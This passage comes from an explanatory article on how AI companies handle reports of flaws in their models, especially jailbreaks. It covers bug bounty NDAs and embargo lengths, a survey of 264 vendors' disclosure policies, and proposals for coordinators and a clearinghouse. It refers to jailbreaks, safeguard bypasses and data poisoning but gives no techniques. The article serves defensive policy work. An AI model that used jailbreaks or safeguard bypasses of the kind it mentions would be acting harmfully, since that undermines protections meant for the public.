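The NDAs are harder to judge. It may be right to withhold indefinitely a technique for getting weapons advice, but these agreements also cover facts that would be safe to publish, such as how long a repair took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to let participants inform governments and other affected vendors, which would speed up repairs without making the technique public.

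NDAs can also discourage people from reporting. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anybody would sign one to tell a company what is wrong with it when they might not be paid. Two possible reasons are the $50,000 reward and, for Anthropic's participants, free access to a model for testing. But when OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, most of the reactions on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, were critical, and one person with relevant interests called the NDA "a lot to ask". Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers post their findings on X without any embargo. A strict NDA may therefore cause some jailbreaks to become public sooner.

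Anthropic has loosened similar restrictions for flaws in ordinary software. The companies in Project Glasswing originally worked under confidentiality agreements, which an Anthropic spokeswoman said they had requested. In May 2026 Anthropic began letting them share findings with other companies' security teams and the public, Tech Brew reported. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks (Quartz, 2026). A jailbreak that unlocks hacking skills in several companies' models could well be such a risk.

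### How these companies report other people's flaws

The same companies allow less time for fixes when they find flaws in somebody else's software. From January 2027, Anthropic will give vendors 30 or 45 days instead of 90. If a vendor hasn't responded after 15 days, Anthropic plans to take the flaw to an outside coordinator and publish when the period runs out. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days and perhaps seven more. Anthropic usually withholds the technical details for 30 days after a patch.

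Google's Project Zero also gives vendors 90 days, falling to 30 by 2028. OpenAI sets no strict timeline, either for flaws it finds in others' products or for flaws others find in its own. When it finds a flaw, it may publish without the vendor's consent if the vendor is unresponsive or "has not acted with appropriate diligence". It doesn't give outside finders the same right when OpenAI is slow to act. It also generally doesn't take part in other companies' bug bounties, so it seldom has to accept terms like its own.

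The difference is hard to justify for ordinary bugs. Anthropic's HackerOne programme covers its infrastructure and code, which can be repaired without retraining. Anthropic can also repair its own servers without waiting for customers to install anything, so it should be able to work faster than many of the developers it gives 30 days. A company can reasonably ask for more time than it gives, as HiddenLayer does, but HiddenLayer at least specifies the number of days it asks for and the number it gives.

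Google is more even-handed, because Project Zero applies the same deadline to Google's products as to other companies' products. But Project Zero has no comparable rule for jailbreaks of Google's models.

Slow retraining and easily copied jailbreaks can justify a longer embargo on model flaws, or withholding the technique after the embargo ends, but the embargo can still have an end date. Anthropic's policy for flaws in other people's software is to start with a deadline and explain any change. Anthropic could do the same for people who report flaws in its own models, with retraining as the obvious reason for a change. Mindgard already takes roughly this approach in its policy for flaws it finds.

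A vendor that can't predict when a new model will be ready could still promise a date for an interim mitigation, which often takes only days or weeks.

### What 264 AI vendors promise

Most AI companies have much less detailed policies than these. Piao and colleagues selected 264 AI vendors from product lists in nine categories compiled by Gartner, a market research firm, leaving out companies that merely put a chatbot on their website. They then searched each vendor's site, bug bounty platforms and the standard files where websites list security contacts, and found disclosure policies for 168 of the vendors.

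The other 96 vendors, or 36 percent, had no public way to report a flaw. Only 48 vendors, or 18 percent, mentioned AI risks in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text of those policies into 422 passages and sorted them by topic. To check the method, two of them independently sorted the same 100 passages, and they largely agreed. The researchers also compared older versions of the policies and recorded 205 changes involving AI between 2018 and August 2025.

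Companies that develop models did better than the rest. Only 8 percent of them had no reporting channel, and about half mentioned AI flaws. But reporting channels often exclude jailbreaks. Of the 11 vendors that mentioned jailbreaks, three accepted reports of them.

Among policies that mentioned AI, 65 percent included a commitment about how the vendor would respond to reports, compared with 31 percent of the others. About 68 vendors, roughly a quarter of the 264, both mentioned AI and made such a commitment. Vendors with more thorough policies were also more likely to mention AI, so the gap doesn't mean that thinking about AI makes a company more responsive.

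A finder learns little about when a flaw will be fixed from a vendor's commitment to respond. Anthropic and OpenAI both aim to acknowledge reports of ordinary flaws within three business days, but neither gives a number of days for the fix. The automated email that Barton-Cooper received would satisfy a promise to acknowledge a report. Piao and colleagues found that vendors' time limits ranged from "within 90 days" to as soon as possible. They counted promises to reply and promises to resolve the problem together, so their percentages don't show how many vendors commit to a repair date.

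A promise to reply within three business days is still useful because, if no acknowledgement arrives, the finder can try another address or approach a coordinator then, instead of discovering on day 89 that nobody has read the report.

The study also casts doubt on OpenAI's reason for excluding some flaws, that they "cannot be fixed directly". Six vendors accepted reports of poisoned training data and only one excluded them, even though a full fix may mean retraining. Four accepted reports of data leakage and two excluded them. Vendors can evidently run a reporting programme for flaws that take a long time to repair. They more often excluded flaws for other reasons, such as a lack of demonstrated harm (eight vendors) or expected model behaviour (seven).

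### Attempts at shared terms

On 25 June 2026 about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites through the Linux Foundation. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), Akrites gives important open-source projects a shared security team and one standard process for disclosing flaws. Nothing equivalent exists for flaws in AI companies' own models, though several groups have proposed parts of one.

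Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process for developers to warn each other of serious risks and share their mitigations. The Frontier Model Forum has since arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want the Forum to publish how much members use it. If one company passes on a jailbreak quickly, the others can start their repairs sooner, and the embargo can be shorter for all of them. But the agreement is between companies, so it doesn't give an outside finder a publication date.

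Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the UK AI Security Institute have suggested principles for programmes that collect ways around AI safeguards, in a joint post titled *From bugs to bypasses* on the institute's website. Professional Security notes that the principles cover both paid and unpaid reporting programmes and draw on the institute's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

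Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the NCSC and the institute want a vendor to define the programme's scope clearly and deal with the weaknesses it can find itself before inviting outsiders. They also want reports to be easy to reproduce and track, for example with unique reference numbers. None of these principles sets a number of days, and the two bodies still list how to mitigate reported weaknesses and how to judge their severity as questions for research. Reference numbers would at least make repair times measurable, because everyone could tell which report a repair was for.

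FLARE-AI, the tool that sends one report to several organisations, comes closest to supplying a deadline. Longpre and colleagues designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and CERT/CC. A finder can use it to send a report to CERT/CC, which normally publishes after 45 days, though the tool sets no embargo of its own. If CERT/CC accepted a model flaw as a case, it would presumably apply that limit, and allow more time if it considered retraining one of its "hard changes".

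A finder who has accepted a vendor's terms may not be free to report a flaw to a coordinator. In its HackerOne terms, Anthropic asks finders not to tell any third party about a flaw before they have written confirmation, and read literally, that includes CERT/CC. The terms allow for reporting similar flaws to other companies but don't mention coordinators. An exception for recognised coordinators would do Anthropic very little harm, especially as it plans to use one itself when other vendors don't answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that FLARE-AI is at an early stage and depends on AI companies choosing to engage with it.

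Their own proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would take jailbreak reports all year round, check who the reporters are and grade each jailbreak against a common standard. It would then tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo that allows "reasonable time to fix". Companies could share attack examples through it to train their classifiers, so a vendor with few examples of its own could catch up quickly. When the embargo ended, the clearinghouse would help the finder publish and would pay them a reward funded by the companies.

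Barton-Cooper and Gleave recall that software embargoes used to last "a few months", but they don't propose a number of days. "Reasonable" could mean two weeks for a classifier and six months for a new model, so the clearinghouse would have to decide how long each embargo should last. It would also depend on funding from the companies whose delays it judged. A company that disliked a deadline could threaten to leave, unless governments or customers expected it to take part.

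Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the clearinghouse's published repair times could become a basis for mandatory deadlines. The clearinghouse would need to record interim mitigations and full fixes separately. Otherwise, a vendor that added a weak filter on day 5 and never retrained would look far better than one that added the same filter and then finished retraining on day 180.
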